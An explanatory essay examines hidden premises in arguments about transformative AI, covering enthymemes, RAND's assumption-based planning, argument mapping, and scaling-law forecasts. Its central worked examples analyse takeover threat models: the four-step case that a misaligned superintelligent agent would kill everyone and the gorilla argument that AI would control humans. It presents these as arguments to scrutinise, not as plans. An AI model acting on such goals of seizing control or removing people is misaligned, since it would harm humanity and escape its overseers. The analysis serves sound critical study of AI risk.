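# Hidden load-bearing steps in arguments about transformative AI

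## What makes a step load-bearing, and how it stays hidden

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effect on society would match or exceed that of the industrial revolution. Informed people disagree about what it would bring. Some expect a catastrophe that could end in human extinction, and some expect great material abundance. Others expect neither, because they think the technology will fall short or that societies will absorb it as they absorbed electricity. No one can observe the outcome in advance, so people argue from what they know about present systems, in a handful of steps, to a claim about the future.

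A load-bearing step is a premise or inference whose denial would make the conclusion fail or become much less probable. A hidden step is one that the argument needs but the arguer leaves unstated or states without support. When a step is both, readers may accept or reject the conclusion without having examined the claim it depends on.

### Premises, stated and unstated

In logic, an argument has premises, a conclusion and an inference, which is the move from the premises to the conclusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. For example, if every toaster is a gold object, and every gold object is a time machine, then every toaster is a time machine. This argument is valid but unsound,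 because both premises are false. An unsound argument may still have a true conclusion, so refuting one argument for an AI catastrophe doesn't show that there will be no catastrophe, and the same holds for refuting an argument for safety.

Few people write out every premise. An argument with an unstated premise or conclusion is called an enthymeme. Lander University's *Enthymemes* gives the example that Balbus is avaricious and therefore unhappy. The inference depends on the premise that all avaricious people are unhappy, which looks much more doubtful once someone writes it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informal Logic* discusses a real case, in which a Humane Society co-ordinator wanted an organiser of dog fights sent to prison because minor penalties would not deter him. This argument also depends on the claims that penalties ought to deter and that prison deters better.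 Anyone who thinks punishment should aim at restitution can accept the stated premise and still reject the conclusion. Unstated premises like these, which link the evidence to the conclusion, are called bridge premises.

In arguments about AI, an agent is a system that pursues goals on its own initiative, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task. An AI is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend, and to align it is to give it the intended ones. Alignment is a problem because of how developers make these systems. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* says that they start from a random system and repeatedly modify it towards the behaviour they want, so they neither design nor understand the resulting mechanism. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss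 of humanity's prospects, and "doom" is the informal word for one caused by AI.

### From important to load-bearing assumptions

The idea of a load-bearing assumption has a history in military planning. In the late 1980s RAND, a nonprofit research institution, was helping the US Army plan up to thirty years ahead. The Army had been extrapolating trends, which is unreliable over such a long period. RAND's researchers proposed starting instead from the assumptions behind an existing plan and asking which might fail, a method they named assumption-based planning.

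Dewar, Builder and colleagues gave the original definition of a load-bearing assumption in *Assumption-Based Planning* (1993), though they used the word "important". They called an assumption important if its negation would lead to significant changes in an organisation's operations or plans, and warned that this was not the usual sense of the word. For example, the Army expected to fight alongside other nations' forces and had spent heavily on preparing for it, but the assumption was not important because the Army's plan would have stayed the same if it had fought alone. The assumption that American long-range weapons would be effective was important, because the plan made little sense without it. The team found 23 assumptions under the Army's concept for future battle, 15 explicit and eight implicit. In the sample they published, only the implicit ones were arguably important.

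*Assumption-Based Planning*, Dewar's 2002 book that grew out of the Army work, described load-bearing assumptions as those on which a plan's success most heavily rests, and noted that earlier publications had called them important. Dewar distinguished load from vulnerability, which is an assumption's exposure to future events. His example is a plan for a romantic dinner. The assumption that the other person is free that evening is always load-bearing, but it is vulnerable on a first date and probably solid on a spouse's birthday. The assumption that the guest likes seafood is also load-bearing and vulnerable, and the planner may well never think of it.

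The idea also applies to arguments, with the conclusion replacing the plan and disputability replacing vulnerability. A premise is at risk when a reasonable person could reject it, whether or not any event will overturn it.

### Two ways to measure load

By the logical test, a step is load-bearing in an argument if the conclusion no longer follows when the step is deleted. The test is quick and needs no numbers, but its result is only yes or no. It also covers one argument at a time, so it can't show whether the conclusion has other support.

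Most arguments about the future are not deductive anyway. Their authors want to show that something is probable, and for these a second measure fits better. Write C for the conclusion and S for the step. The probability of C is then an average over the case where S is true and the case where it is false:

P(C) = P(C|S)P(S) + P(C|not S)(1 − P(S))

Here P(C|S) is the probability of the conclusion given that the step is true. The weight on the step is the difference between the two conditional probabilities:

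weight = P(C|S) − P(C|not S)

Suppose someone puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.30 if S is true and 0.02 if S is false. The weight of S is the difference, 0.28. If she thinks S is as likely as not, her overall probability of catastrophe is 0.30 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.16. If a critic then persuades her to lower P(S) from 0.5 to 0.25, her probability of catastrophe falls by 0.07 to 0.09. That fall equals the weight multiplied by the change in P(S). If the two conditional probabilities had been 0.16 and 0.15, the weight would have been 0.01, and a complete refutation of S would have lowered her probability of catastrophe by only half a percentage point.

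The same arithmetic applies to disagreement between people. If two people share both conditional probabilities but one gives S a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, their probabilities of catastrophe are 0.272 and 0.048. The gap of 0.224 is the weight, 0.28, times their difference over S, 0.8. A step can therefore produce a large disagreement about the conclusion only if it has weight and people differ over it.

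The measure is a difference, so it gives every step a low weight when the conclusion is improbable with or without the step. A step that raises a probability from 0.0001 to 0.004 has a weight below 0.004, yet it makes the conclusion forty times as probable, so for rare disasters the ratio is also worth checking. P(C|not S) is also hard to estimate, because it requires imagining that S is false, and people who are sure of S seldom do that.

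### Six ways to hide a step

A load-bearing step can be hidden without anyone intending to hide it. Dewar, Builder and colleagues divided implicit assumptions into unrecognised ones, which planners did not know they were making, and suppressed ones, which planners knew about but left unsaid. The Army's planners had not noticed that they were counting on at least parity in long-range weapons, but they presumably had noticed their assumption that a separate Army would still exist in fifteen years. Dewar and colleagues worried most about judgments that an organisation had come to treat as "facts". Logicians have also suspected people of leaving steps out to hide bad reasoning. John Neville Keynes, whom Lander University quotes, observed that fallacious arguments are "seldom completely stated", since a full statement would expose them sooner.

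An arguer can hide a step in at least six ways.

- Leaving it unstated. AI will speed up the invention of dangerous technologies and widen access to them, therefore AI threatens humanity's existence. The missing step is that somebody would use them, and AI Impacts lists exactly this as an objection.
- Changing a word's meaning midway. A chess program has the goal of winning, so AI systems have goals, so they will resist anyone who interferes with their goals. "Goal" begins as a description of what a program computes and ends as something that a system would defend.
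- Sliding from "could" to "will". A misaligned system could copy itself to other computers, and after it has done so nobody will be able to switch it off.
- Building the conclusion into a definition. Real intelligence includes wisdom, so a really intelligent machine would not harm anyone. The definition does all the work, and the dangerous machine is still possible under another name.
- Letting an analogy replace a mechanism. Humans dominate other animals because of their superior abilities, so an AI "species" with abilities superior to ours will dominate humans.
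- Fixing an assumption inside a model's parameter. An economic model forecasts explosive growth because its author has set one number so that machines can replace workers in every task.

The last is probably the hardest for an outsider to catch, because the assumption looks like a technical setting. Dewar advised a manufacturing company with a similar hidden assumption in late 2000. Its planning documents appeared to take for granted that the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was a bit surprised when the consultants listed this as an assumption, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

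An analogy hides a step differently, by giving the reader a true and vivid fact in place of a general claim. For example, the fact that humans dominate other species can stand in for the claim that greater ability brings dominance. AI Impacts raises two objections to that claim. Elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but don't dominate them, and humans may owe their position more to culture and accumulated knowledge than to individual brains. These objections don't show that AI would be harmless, but they do show that anyone making the argument has to explain how superior ability would lead to control.

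People's recommendations can also reveal their hidden assumptions. *Assumption-Based Planning and Force XXI*, a later study for the Army by Dewar, Isaacson and Leed, matched each planned action to the assumption about the world that called for it. Some actions had no match. Planners rarely act without a reason, so an unmatched action pointed to an unwritten assumption that might endanger the whole plan. Readers of an AI policy proposal can likewise ask what its author must believe for the proposal to make sense.

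### The four-step case for doom

The case for expecting AI to kill everyone has a short form that makes a convenient test:

1. People will build superintelligent AI.
2. It will be an agent with long-term goals.
3. People will not be able to align it.
4. A misaligned superintelligent agent will kill everyone, or do something about as bad.

If any of the four premises is deleted, the conclusion no longer follows. Without the first, nobody builds the machine that the others describe. Without the second, the machine is very capable but has no goals of its own. Without the third, its goals may be just what its developers intended. The fourth is the bridge premise, since it alone connects unintended goals with anyone's death. All four are therefore load-bearing in the logical sense, but this is unsurprising, because the list has no redundant premises and every premise in such a list passes the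 deletion test.

The probabilistic measure is more informative, provided C means an existential catastrophe from AI by any route. Suppose step 2 is false and superintelligent systems have no long-term goals. People could still use them to invent weapons, or a small group could use them to impose a future that everyone else would call catastrophic. AI Impacts lists both as separate arguments, and neither requires an AI with aims of its own. So P(C|not S) is noticeably above zero when S is step 2. The same is true of step 3, since an aligned AI serves whoever controls it. Denying step 1 lowers the probability of C more because it weakens nearly every route, though AI well short of superintelligence might still help somebody make a pathogen.

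The argument also depends on claims beyond its four stated steps, and the word "misaligned" hides one of them. In step 3, it need only mean that the system has some goal its developers did not intend. In step 4, it has to mean that the system has a goal that would lead to human extinction if a superintelligence pursued it. A system with an unintended goal of giving long answers is misaligned in the first sense, but getting from there to extinction takes a further argument. People have offered such arguments, and they may be right, but the four-step version does not include one.

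AI Impacts gives a fuller version, in which developers build or select systems for high competence, and that competence gives the systems the power to achieve their goals. Its conclusion is also milder: AIs will control the future and direct it against human welfare. Because the step from competence to power is explicit, critics can challenge it directly. They can object that power takes many forms, and that an advantage in competence may not outweigh all the others. They can also object that the argument seems to apply to corporations, so anyone defending it has to explain why corporations are not an existential risk.

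The table sorts some of what the four-step case leaves unsaid.

| Unstated claim | Effect on the conclusion if the claim is false | Can a reasonable person dispute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and computer chips remain available | The conclusion fails | Hardly |
| The AI is conscious | None, since a planner without experiences could do the same harm | Yes, and people do |
| Developers will deploy a system that they cannot align | The conclusion becomes much less probable | Yes |
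| Failures of weaker systems will not lead to a remedy in time | The conclusion becomes much less probable | Yes |
| The AI can overcome everyone who resists it, including people with other AIs | The conclusion becomes much less probable | Yes |
| Most unintended goals, pursued to the limit, require removing people | The conclusion becomes much less probable | Yes |

The first two rows are harmless omissions. The argument depends heavily on the supply of electricity, which nobody doubts, and it does not need consciousness, which is among the most disputed topics in philosophy. A defender of the four-step case needs to account for the remaining four rows.

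### Why most omissions are harmless

Omitting a step is a fault only if the step is load-bearing and disputable. These two factors multiply, so if either is close to zero, writing the step down would change nobody's mind about the conclusion. This limits the demand to state assumptions, which a defender may say has no end. The defender is right that a critic can always find one more unstated assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that all arguments rely on many assumptions, and Dewar found that any significant plan contains dozens or hundreds, most of them either not load-bearing or not vulnerable. One of his examples is that the sun will rise tomorrow.

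A step can be disputable even if nobody in the arguer's own circle disputes it. Dewar warns that an assumption can become unchallengeable because everyone in an organisation accepts it. He recalls that a group of American officers met in 1940 to identify events that might lead to conflict. One of them suggested a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismissed it out of hand. Agreement among people who share a profession and a reading list is weak evidence that a step is safe, whether or not they fear AI.

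A critic who supplies a missing premise can easily make it stronger than the argument requires and then refute that stronger version. The logician Michael Scriven advises making the assumption strong enough for the argument to work and no stronger. In the analogy with species, for example, elephants and beetles are counterexamples to the premise that "the more intelligent species always dominates." The argument would work as well with a weaker premise that beetles don't refute, such as that a group which surpassed humans in whatever gave humans their dominance would probably come to dominate them. The University of Idaho's guide to reconstructing arguments adds that critics should hold the steps they supply more tentatively than the ones the arguer stated.

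Another response is to draw a weaker conclusion. *A simple argument that AI poses nontrivial danger* opens with the complaint that arguments about extinction often assume far too much without making the assumptions explicit. It offers two premises instead. The first is that AI is likely to change every aspect of life, in a short time, more than anything has since our species began. The second is that such change is hard to steer, especially when powerful parties have different interests. The paper concludes only that the result could possibly be very bad for human flourishing, which follows from the premises with few added assumptions. It explicitly takes no position on how likely extinction is.

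The saving is smaller than it looks. The first premise is an enormous claim that the author states without support, so it is a hidden step by the definition above. The mere possibility of danger also gives no reason to act, since almost anything is possible. The author then recommends capable governments and a deeper understanding of the technology. Those may be good ideas anyway, but deriving them from the danger requires a further premise about how probable a danger must be to justify the effort of guarding against it.

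## Reconstructing an argument and drawing its map

An argument map is a diagram in which boxes hold claims and lines show which claims support or oppose others. Drawing one exposes hidden steps because the mapper has to write out every premise separately and show what it supports, which a prose writer can skip. The logician Richard Whately drew such maps in the early nineteenth century. Few people followed him until the 1990s, when programmers began writing software to draw them. Tim van Gelder, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, developed some of the best-known programs and a way of teaching with them.

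### Five steps

In *Using computer-aided argument mapping to teach reasoning*, Davies, Barnett and van Gelder describe a procedure for students that reduces to five steps when objections are included.

1. Find the conclusion. Asking "What's the point?" usually turns it up, even when the arguer has left it out. An advertiser who says that bigger burgers are better, and that the burgers are bigger at Jack's, wants people to conclude that Jack's burgers are better.
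2. List the stated premises. Each should be one complete sentence that could be true or false, with no "because" or "therefore" joining two claims inside it. Repetitions and rhetorical questions go.
3. Group the premises that work only together. Suppose someone wants a holiday in Rome because it is beautiful, and also because the trip would allow a visit to relatives, which is overdue. The beauty of Rome is a reason by itself. The overdue visit is a reason to go to Rome only if the relatives can be visited from there, so those two claims belong together.
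4. Add what is missing.
5. Attach each objection to the premise or inference it attacks. "The relatives will be away" attacks the premise that the trip would allow a visit. "We have already seen Rome" grants that the city is beautiful and denies that this is a reason to go, so it attacks an inference.

The grouping shows which reasons fail when an objection succeeds. If the relatives will be away, the whole reason about visiting them fails, but the reason about beauty is unaffected.

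### Two checks for missing premises

Adding what is missing is the hardest step, and van Gelder's method includes two rules for it, quoted here from Reasoning Lab's online tutorial *Simple Argument Structure*. The Rabbit Rule requires every significant word, phrase or concept in the conclusion to appear in a premise, because nobody can pull a rabbit out of a hat without first putting it in. The Holding Hands Rule requires every significant term that appears in a premise but not the conclusion to appear in another premise. Under these rules, no significant term may occur only once.

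The University of Melbourne's *Workshop 2 Slides* (2023) apply the Rabbit Rule to the argument that schools should ban uniforms because uniforms are expensive. Banning appears in the conclusion but in no premise, so the argument needs a premise like "we should ban expensive things". Writing that premise out shows that it is too strong, since it would also ban ambulances. A better premise would be that schools shouldn't make parents buy expensive things that children could do without.

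An example in CAUL OER Collective's *Implicit premises* illustrates the Holding Hands Rule. The premises are that a pet called Squeaky is a mouse and that rodents' teeth keep growing for life, and the conclusion is that Squeaky's teeth will keep growing for life. Everything in the conclusion appears in a premise. But "mouse" and "rodents" each occur only once, so the argument needs the unstated premise that mice are rodents.

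### The gorilla argument

A popular argument about AI runs as follows: humans control gorillas because humans are more intelligent; AI will be more intelligent than humans; so AI will control humans. This compact version of the analogy between species has two stated premises. The "because" in the first marks an explanation rather than an inference, since nobody needs persuading that humans control gorillas. The premise therefore goes on the map as a single causal claim.

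The argument passes the Rabbit Rule, since "AI", "control" and "humans" all occur in the premises. It fails the Holding Hands Rule because "gorillas" occurs in only one premise and not in the conclusion. Although both premises contain "more intelligent", nothing connects gorillas with AI. The argument needs a premise that whatever advantage gave humans control over gorillas would also give control over humans to anything that had the same advantage over them. The quickest repair would be a stronger premise, that the more intelligent party always controls the less intelligent one, but this is false because elephants are more intelligent than beetles and don't control them.

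The two stated premises can use "intelligent" in different senses, but sharing the word makes them seem enough to show that AI would have the same advantage. When the word is applied to humans and gorillas, it covers everything that put humans on top, which may include language, cooperation and knowledge handed down over generations, whereas for AI it often means performance on mental tasks. The rules cover concepts as well as words, so a mapper who replaces "intelligent" with these two meanings finds two concepts that occur once each. The argument then needs a premise to connect them.

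| | Claim | Stated or added | What it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | AI will control humans. | Stated | Conclusion |
| B | AI will surpass humans at mental tasks. | Stated, reworded | A, together with C and D |
| C | Whatever surpasses humans at mental tasks will surpass them in the abilities that gave humans control over gorillas. | Added | A, together with B and D |
| D | Whatever surpasses humans in those abilities will control humans. | Added | A, together with B and C |
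| E | Humans control gorillas because humans surpass them in those abilities. | Stated, reworded | D, together with F |
| F | An advantage that gave humans control over gorillas would give control over humans to anything that had it over them. | Added | D, together with E |

The reworded claim about gorillas, E, is true almost by definition, and the dispute is now about the two bridge premises, C and F. AI Impacts' objection that humans may owe their position to culture more than to individual brains now applies to C. A defender can reply that AI systems learn from human writing, which contains much of that culture.

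The most natural objection to F is that people build AI, choose its goals and decide when to switch it on, at least to begin with, whereas gorillas did none of this with humans. Someone can raise this objection while accepting both of the original premises, so in the two-premise version it applies only to the inference and is easy to dismiss as irrelevant. On the map, it is placed as an objection to F. The usual reply, that developers can't yet reliably give an AI the goals they intend, goes below it as an objection to the objection.

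The checks miss at least one hidden step. An advantage makes control possible, but a group that has the advantage will take control only if it wants something that control would help it get. The original argument has no term for wanting, so no term is left unmatched and both rules are satisfied. A mapper has to find this step by asking how the advantage would lead to control, and should then split F into the claim that AI would be able to control humans and the claim that it would do so.

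### The premise that makes any argument valid

A mapper can also make any argument valid by adding the premise that if the stated premises hold, so does the conclusion. Here the added premise would be "If humans control gorillas because humans are more intelligent, and AI will be more intelligent than humans, then AI will control humans." The completed argument passes both of van Gelder's checks, because the new premise repeats every term. But the same move works even when the stated premises are irrelevant, as in an argument that AI will be harmless because elephants are heavy. Anyone who doubted the original inference will doubt the added premise for the same reasons, so the mapper has learned nothing about where the argument might go wrong.

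A useful added premise gives a critic something new to examine. F does this because it makes the advantage what carries over from one case to the other, so a critic can ask what else about gorillas mattered. In *The Problem of Missing Premises*, the philosopher Trudy Govier is wary of adding premises. She compares the missing premise to a deus ex machina, because a critic can bring one in whenever a favoured interpretation needs saving.

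Usually, several additions will pass the checks and go beyond the bare conditional. Under the principle of charity, the mapper should choose the one that gives the arguer the strongest case. Here that means choosing F over the general law about intelligence, which is false and which few people who use the gorilla argument would defend. But charity can go too far. A reader who knows the literature on AI might add premises about goals, self-preservation and resources, and end up with a much better argument that the speaker never had in mind. In Govier's *A Dialogic Exercise*, a character called Lysis argues that an evaluator has no duty to repair an argument before judging it, since she will probably repair it by her own standards and so distort it. Govier says her own view is closer to his.

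How much the mapper should repair an argument seems to depend on the purpose. To judge whether a particular author has made a case, the mapper should add only what that author would probably accept. If the question is whether AI will control humans, the mapper should build the best version of the argument, even from other people's ideas, because refuting a weak version would do very little to answer it.

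### Evidence that mapping improves reasoning

Most of the evidence comes from university courses. Van Gelder, Bissett and Cumming (2004), in *Cultivating Expertise in Informal Reasoning*, tested 232 Melbourne students before and after a twelve-week course built around mapping exercises. They used the California Critical Thinking Skills Test, which has 34 multiple-choice questions. The average score rose from 18.82 to 22.40. The test's standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, is 4.46, so the gain was 0.80 standard deviations, which would lift a student from the middle of the group to about the 79th percentile.

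The study had no control group. From other research, van Gelder and colleagues estimated that first-year students would have gained about 0.3 anyway, and credited the remaining 0.5 to the practice. Students who practised more did gain more, but the correlation was only about 0.3, and keener students may both practise more and learn more.

In *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, van Gelder (2015) pooled 26 before-and-after studies, many of them unpublished. The average effect size was about 0.7, rising to 0.85 in the 15 courses that used mapping most intensively. Clearing House Unterricht (2023) reports an average of 0.30 in a large meta-analysis of all kinds of critical-thinking teaching, though the students, tests and study designs differ between the two collections. Van Gelder acknowledged that nobody had run a randomised trial.

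Van Gelder also had a stake in the result, since he developed the method and its software, so other people's results matter more. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, another teacher reports a gain of about 0.72 with the same method. But in *How do you help your students to achieve really worthwhile gains* (2006), Van Gelder complained that outside tests usually failed to match his results because they left out a crucial ingredient, most importantly the large amount of practice. He may be right, but if so, the gains come from months of supervised practice with maps, and someone who draws a map or two shouldn't expect them.

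*Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) provides better evidence, because the study had a comparison group and a better test. In seminars of fifteen, 105 Princeton first-years learned to map passages from professional philosophy, while 56 other first-years formed the comparison group. Both groups answered logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, at the start and end of the term. On average, the seminar students improved by 2.6 questions and the others by 0.48, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. In a smaller comparison, a grader who didn't know which students had taken the seminar scored the seminar students' essays 0.87 standard deviations higher.

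Cullen and colleagues note that when students in other recent studies took both tests, their gains on the LSAT questions were only a third as large as those on the California test. The older averages may therefore overstate the benefit. The Princeton study is also limited because students were not assigned to groups at random. The seminar students got hours of weekly practice and detailed feedback, while the comparison group got no special training in analysing arguments. Cullen and colleagues say they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the diagrams.

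Later reviews have not closed this gap. *Charting the field* (2025) reviews 45 studies of argument visualisation in higher education and reports that robust evidence is still scarce and large controlled experiments are few. In *Argumentative Reasoning*, Ricco (2025) finds compelling evidence that skill in argument is associated with better academic outcomes, but this evidence concerns argument training in general.

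On balance, an intensive course centred on argument mapping probably makes students better at analysing arguments. The course studies measured test scores and essays, but they did not measure whether people who map arguments make more accurate forecasts, which is what a reader of arguments about AI would most like to know.

### Maps of the AI debate

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) is the most ambitious attempt to map the debate about AI catastrophe by hand. In *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, Meyer describes how MTAIR incorporated a well-known argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. The project's model treats Carlsmith's chain of premises as an "inside view", which reasons through the steps by which a catastrophe might happen, and weighs it against "outside view" estimates. Meyer estimates that converting Carlsmith's argument into such a model by hand might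 take an expert days.

Meyer's own system, AMTAIR, uses language models to automate the work. In *AMTAIR*, Meyer explains that a model first reads a text and writes out its structure in Argdown, a plain-text format in which indentation shows which claims bear on which. The model then adds probabilities, using the author's own where the text gives them and otherwise estimating them from words such as "likely". Ordinary software turns the result into a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain claims with arrows for direct influence. Each claim has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the claims that influence it. A claim with three yes-or-no influences needs eight such probabilities. The system turned Carlsmith's argument into a network of 23 claims and 29 arrows within minutes.

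Meyer gives no measured accuracy for these extractions. Comprehensive validation "remains future work", and the 70–80% structural accuracy mentioned in the text is a level at which Meyer thinks the system could be useful. Meyer does report a comparison between two people who independently mapped a different paper by hand, taking four to six hours each. They agreed almost perfectly on the structure, but some of their probabilities differed by as much as 30 percentage points. This suggests that the probabilities in such a network depend heavily on which person or system reads the text.

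Even the simplest published example, about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, contains a slip. Rain has a probability of 0.2, and the sprinkler runs with probability 0.01 if it rains and 0.4 if it doesn't. The sprinkler's overall probability should be 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.322. The extracted table lists 0.322 for the wet grass and about 0.448 for the sprinkler, so the two values appear to have been swapped. Meyer's check that probabilities sum to one would not catch this.

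Stronger models have since replaced the GPT-4 and Claude models that AMTAIR ran on, so its extractions would probably be better today. Another recent tool, Microsoft's Claimify (2025), extracts verifiable claims from complex texts, but Meyer thinks preserving the structure of the argument is still a formidable problem.

A Bayesian network also has no natural place for a premise about why one event would lead to another, because its arrows represent influence between events. This is a drawback for finding hidden steps, and better language models won't remove it. In a network of the gorilla argument, an arrow would run from "AI surpasses humans" to "AI controls humans", and both bridge premises would be combined into a single conditional probability. A reader who saw a probability of 0.6 wouldn't know which of the two premises its author doubted. The Argdown stage could keep both premises,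 but only if the language model noticed them, and Meyer lists implicit assumptions among the likely causes of error.

### Reading a whole literature for tacit assumptions

A map covers one argument at a time. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, instead looked for tacit assumptions across the academic literature on existential risk from AI. They searched the scholarly databases Scopus and Web of Science on 27 September 2024 and found 233 records, or 188 after removing duplicates. They kept 110 after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the papers. At least two of the three reviewers read each paper in the final set.

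Bareis and colleagues asked how the papers define AI, how they treat time and probability, and what background conditions they discuss. Many papers define AI by comparison with humans, as a rival that will overtake them. Many bring in consciousness, sentience or autonomy, often without evidence that a machine could have them. Numerical estimates of when AI will escape control, or how likely it is to do so, are very common, and Bareis and colleagues think these numbers make speculation seem precise. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, money, infrastructure and politics that AI development depends on.

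These findings show which assumptions are common, which a single map couldn't, but they don't show which are load-bearing. Consciousness is the clearest case, because a paper may assume it without needing it. Checking this would require reconstructing the argument of each paper that makes the assumption. The review also mostly uses phrases such as "many papers", so a reader can't tell whether an assumption appears in thirty of the 81 papers or in sixty.

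The sample also limits the findings. Bareis and colleagues chose indexed journals because they expected more rigorous argument there, and they acknowledge that this leaves out some views in the field. They cite an earlier review that found publications without peer review dominate this debate. Much of the detailed argument for AI risk, and much of the criticism of it, first appeared in preprints, blogs and forum posts, so a step missing from the journal papers may be defended at length elsewhere. The search is also more than two years old, which is a long time in this field.

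Bareis and colleagues conclude that existential risks from AI are speculative "wishful worries" rather than plausible futures that policymakers must prioritise. That conclusion depends on a bridge premise of its own, that a danger is implausible if the published arguments for it rest on unsupported assumptions. This premise might be false, since a danger can be real even when the arguments for it are poor.

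Their finding about material conditions is the most likely to matter. One of the few exceptions they identify is a paper by Thorstad, who argues that improvement in AI will eventually run into resource constraints and the laws of physics. Any forecast that extends the growth of recent years depends on there being enough chips and electricity to sustain it, at a price developers can pay, and whether there will be is open to dispute.

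## From scaling laws to transformative AI

Forecasts that extend the recent growth of AI usually begin with a scaling law, a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size, data or training compute. The argument from scaling laws to transformative AI has four stated steps:

1. A model's error falls predictably as developers spend more compute on training it.
2. Training compute will keep growing.
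3. Lower error brings broader ability.
4. Broad ability transforms the economy.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He estimated that training compute was growing by about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold) a year and that better algorithms were worth another half, so "effective compute" grew about tenfold a year. He added the gains from "unhobbling" models, which means removing avoidable handicaps such as a lack of tools. He compared GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He argued that a second jump of that size would come by the end of 2027 and could plausibly produce a model able to do an AI researcher's job. Accepting this, he wrote, required only "believing in straight lines on a graph".

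The straight lines show trends in compute and efficiency. The progression from preschooler to student to researcher is an analogy that doesn't come from any scaling law. To reach its conclusion from those trends, the argument needs at least four more premises: lower error turns into skills, past growth in inputs will continue, high test scores carry over to real work, and a model that can do something at its best can also do it reliably.

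### What the formula predicts

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how to measure the model's error with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given the first three words, and its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate". The loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of this error over all the tokens in a test set. A loss of 0.91 means that the correct token typically got a probability of about 40%, because e^(−0.91) is about 0.40.

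A scaling law for compute has the form

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to past training runs. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited compute because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is reducible.

Suppose α is 0.05, close to the value that Jared Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 with a formula that left out E. Ten times the compute then multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%. Halving the reducible loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or roughly a million times. Aschenbrenner's best guess was that effective compute would rise 100,000-fold in the four years after GPT-4, which would cut the reducible loss by 44%. The formula doesn't show whether a 44% cut would take a model from the level of a high-school student to that of an AI researcher.

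### From lower error to new skills

A member of the OpenAI team that trained GPT-4.5 has stated this bridge premise openly. Lockwood's notes on *GPT 4.5* quote them as saying that lower loss means "greater intelligence in all these intangible, amazing, mysterious ways". But by using the word "mysterious", the speaker concedes that nobody can explain why the premise holds.

The best public evidence for it is *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published on 22 November 2026, which reports the loss of OpenAI's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a model that has only been through pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, measured the loss on the company's own code, held out of training. He argues that most other techniques only harness the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. Yang (2026), writing for the Chinese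 news site DoNews, lists the loss values and the abilities that Pachocki associates with them.

| Loss | Ability |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Transformative results in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solving one long-open mathematical problem after another |

Ability rose each time the loss fell, as the premise requires, but Pachocki matched abilities to loss values after the fact. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent proponent of the view that AI will cause human extinction, remarked that nobody had predicted which ability would appear at which value. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, which largely welcomes the measure. According to Yang, Pachocki expects further abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 that nobody yet knows how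 to test for. This supports a forecast that new abilities will appear but not a forecast of which ones, and step 4 needs abilities of a particular kind.

Nobody knows E for this code either, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge. With an exponent of 0.05, lowering the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the effective compute if E were zero, and about 9,000 times if E were 0.5. The real uncertainty is smaller because researchers fit E and the exponent together, and a higher E usually comes with a larger exponent. Still, equal falls in loss can represent very different amounts of progress if one happens close to E.

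A more serious problem for the premise is that ability has also risen greatly while loss stayed about the same. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers and actions. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149. Mowshowitz finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart and differed greatly in ability.

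Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, draws the same conclusion from the company's data in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He writes that loss is useful for forecasting how strong a model will be just after pretraining, but that it misses much of what makes models capable. So lower loss isn't necessary for greater ability. It may well be sufficient for some gains, but the 2026 models combined lower loss with more reinforcement learning, and outsiders can't tell how much each contributed to their performance in mathematics.

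### From past growth to future growth

Aschenbrenner's trend lines can continue only if whatever drove them continues. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast the compute needed for a fixed level of performance shrinks. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 and found that this compute halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly five to 14 months. Over four years, halving every eight months multiplies efficiency by 64, while the ends of the interval give factors of about 11 and nearly 800. A forecaster who extends the central estimate is therefore making a choice that greatly affects the forecast, and a reader who sees only a straight line won't notice it.

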